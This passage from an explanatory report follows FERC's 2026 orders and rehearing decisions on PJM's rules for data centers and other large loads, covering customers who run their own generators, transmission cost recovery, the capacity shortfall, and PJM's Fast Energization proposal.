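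In the order, regulators also faulted PJM's rules for customers who have generators on their own side of the meter. These customers could subtract their generation from their demand, so PJM did not fully count them in its capacity planning. A 300 MW factory that ran entirely on its own generator could appear to need nothing from the grid. If the generator broke down during a heat wave, the factory would add 300 MW of demand for which PJM had not bought capacity.

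This part of the order concerns the Monitor's main worry, that some customers rely on capacity they have not paid for. But JD Supra notes that FERC made no findings on PJM's rules for the capacity market, reliability or resource adequacy. FERC left those issues to the talks that PJM's board was then concluding and asked for a report on them.

Several parties requested rehearing. Under the Federal Power Act, a request counts as denied if FERC does not act on it within 30 days, and the parties can then go to court. FERC's *Notice of Denial of Rehearing by Operation of Law* (2026) recorded such a denial on February 20, but FERC kept considering the arguments. It issued its full answer on June 18, the day it opened the wider case on large loads, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

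In that answer, FERC set terms for the new services and upheld its finding on customers with their own generators. It accepted part of PJM's plan for carrying out the December order and rejected the rest, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026). FERC also required PJM to extend the new services to customers with generators on their own side of the meter.

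### The June 2026 order on large loads

The larger case, docket EL26-67, covers data centers that are not located at power plants, the ones the Monitor's queue would mainly have affected. FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential" and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it.

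FERC identified four gaps:

- PJM had no application process, study procedures or operating requirements written for large loads.
- Its rules did not make the cost of transmission upgrades for large loads clear enough, and it had no standard agreement for recovering that cost.
- It offered no special transmission service for large loads willing to limit their use of the grid.
- Its rules did not properly address power plants that serve a nearby large load.

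The standard agreement is meant to keep other customers from paying if a project fails. Suppose a utility needs a $200 million upgrade to serve a data center, and the developer cancels after the work is done. The utility would normally recover the cost from all the customers who pay for its transmission lines, but under the agreement, the party that requested the service would still owe the money. That is usually the data center's utility, so a state commission may still have to make sure the utility charges the developer rather than households.

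Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reported that consumer advocates from five states told FERC its order failed to address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades among its customers. Publishing the cost of an upgrade makes it easier to charge the right customer, but it does not change the formula that spreads half the cost of a large regional line across every utility zone.

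To avoid disrupting projects already under way, FERC also told PJM to allow a reasonable transition period and time to complete nearly final agreements. The Monitor had left open what to do about developers who had already signed contracts, and FERC's instruction is one answer. It would also let some of the demand behind the current shortage connect under the old rules.

FERC issued the order 87 days after denying the complaint. In March, it ruled that the Monitor had not shown that PJM's tariff was unlawful, but in June it said the tariff appeared unlawful because it lacked rules for large loads. The decisions differ partly because they addressed different issues. The Monitor had asked for a power to refuse service, while the June order concerned how PJM studies and charges for transmission. The June finding is also preliminary, and FERC would have to support it with evidence before imposing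 new rules on PJM.

Even so, FERC's order supports the Monitor's complaint that PJM's rules for large loads were unclear. It also undercuts PJM's request that FERC wait for PJM's own process. Six months after PJM told FERC that its board would soon decide, FERC noted that PJM "has not yet proposed tariff revisions" to deal with the challenges of large loads.

FERC issued similar orders to the other regional operators it regulates and kept the national rulemaking open for the rest of the country, according to White & Case. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to address its concerns. He called this a matter of duty, not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

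### What FERC asked about power plants

The Monitor wanted PJM to test for both transmission and capacity before connecting a data center. FERC's June order proposes rules only for the transmission test. On capacity, FERC wrote that it was concerned about PJM's need to secure enough generation for new large loads and gave PJM 30 days to explain how it would do so. It did not ask PJM to justify connecting data centers when capacity is short.

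PJM replied on July 20 with its *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). PJM's main answer was two plans it was about to file, one for the backstop procurement and one for the curtailment service. PJM, the Monitor and other groups had submitted 24 proposals on these subjects, 13 for the backstop and 11 for service during a shortage.

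The report describes the curtailment plan as a way to maintain reliability "while allowing all large loads to connect to the system". PJM's answer to FERC's question about capacity therefore assumed that it would not make data centers wait for power plants, the assumption the Monitor had challenged in November 2025.

PJM also pointed to four changes that FERC had already approved to bring new capacity online sooner. One lets a new plant take over the grid connection rights of a retiring one. Another is the expedited track for new generation, which accepts up to ten projects a year. If all ten were 600 MW combined-cycle gas plants, each credited with 75% of its capacity, they would add 4,500 MW of accredited capacity, about two-thirds of the July 2026 shortfall. They would still need turbines, permits and several years of construction.

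For the longer term, PJM is considering three ways to redesign its capacity market. One would have suppliers cover the vast majority of demand with long-term commitments, through either their own contracts or central purchases. This could give power plant developers the steady revenue they say they need. Another would rely less on capacity payments and let plants earn more from selling energy and reserves.

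The second option would let parts of the region choose different reliability standards. For example, one state could accept a shortage every five years so that it could buy less capacity, while its neighbor kept the usual standard of one day in ten years. In an emergency, PJM would cut power in the first state before the second. A state that welcomed data centers faster than it added power plants could bear more of the risk itself. But households there would share that risk unless the state made the data centers take the cuts. PJM does not expect to file a redesign with FERC until 2027.

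FERC only required PJM to report on these plans, so it did not have to approve or reject the report. It had to rule on the backstop and curtailment plans when PJM filed them.

### Where the case stands

On November 16, PJM and other major grid operators filed their main proposals in response to the June orders, according to Howland. PJM proposed its Fast Energization plan, under which large loads and power plants would be studied jointly. The plan responds to FERC's concerns about transmission but has no test for capacity.

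Other operators concentrated on flexible loads, clearer costs, and rules for customers who bring their own capacity. Joint study of large loads and their associated power plants is not unique to PJM. MISO, which operates much of the Midwest's grid, had already announced plans to study the two at the same time, as Climate Solutions Law (2026) reported in July. MISO also planned a faster route for plants that serve a large load on the same site and send no power to the wider grid.

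As of early December 2026, FERC had not ruled on the plan, and PJM had asked for a decision by mid-March 2027. LaCerte's warning suggests that FERC may write the transmission rules itself if it rejects the plan. FERC's October ruling on state authority would make a test for capacity harder to impose.
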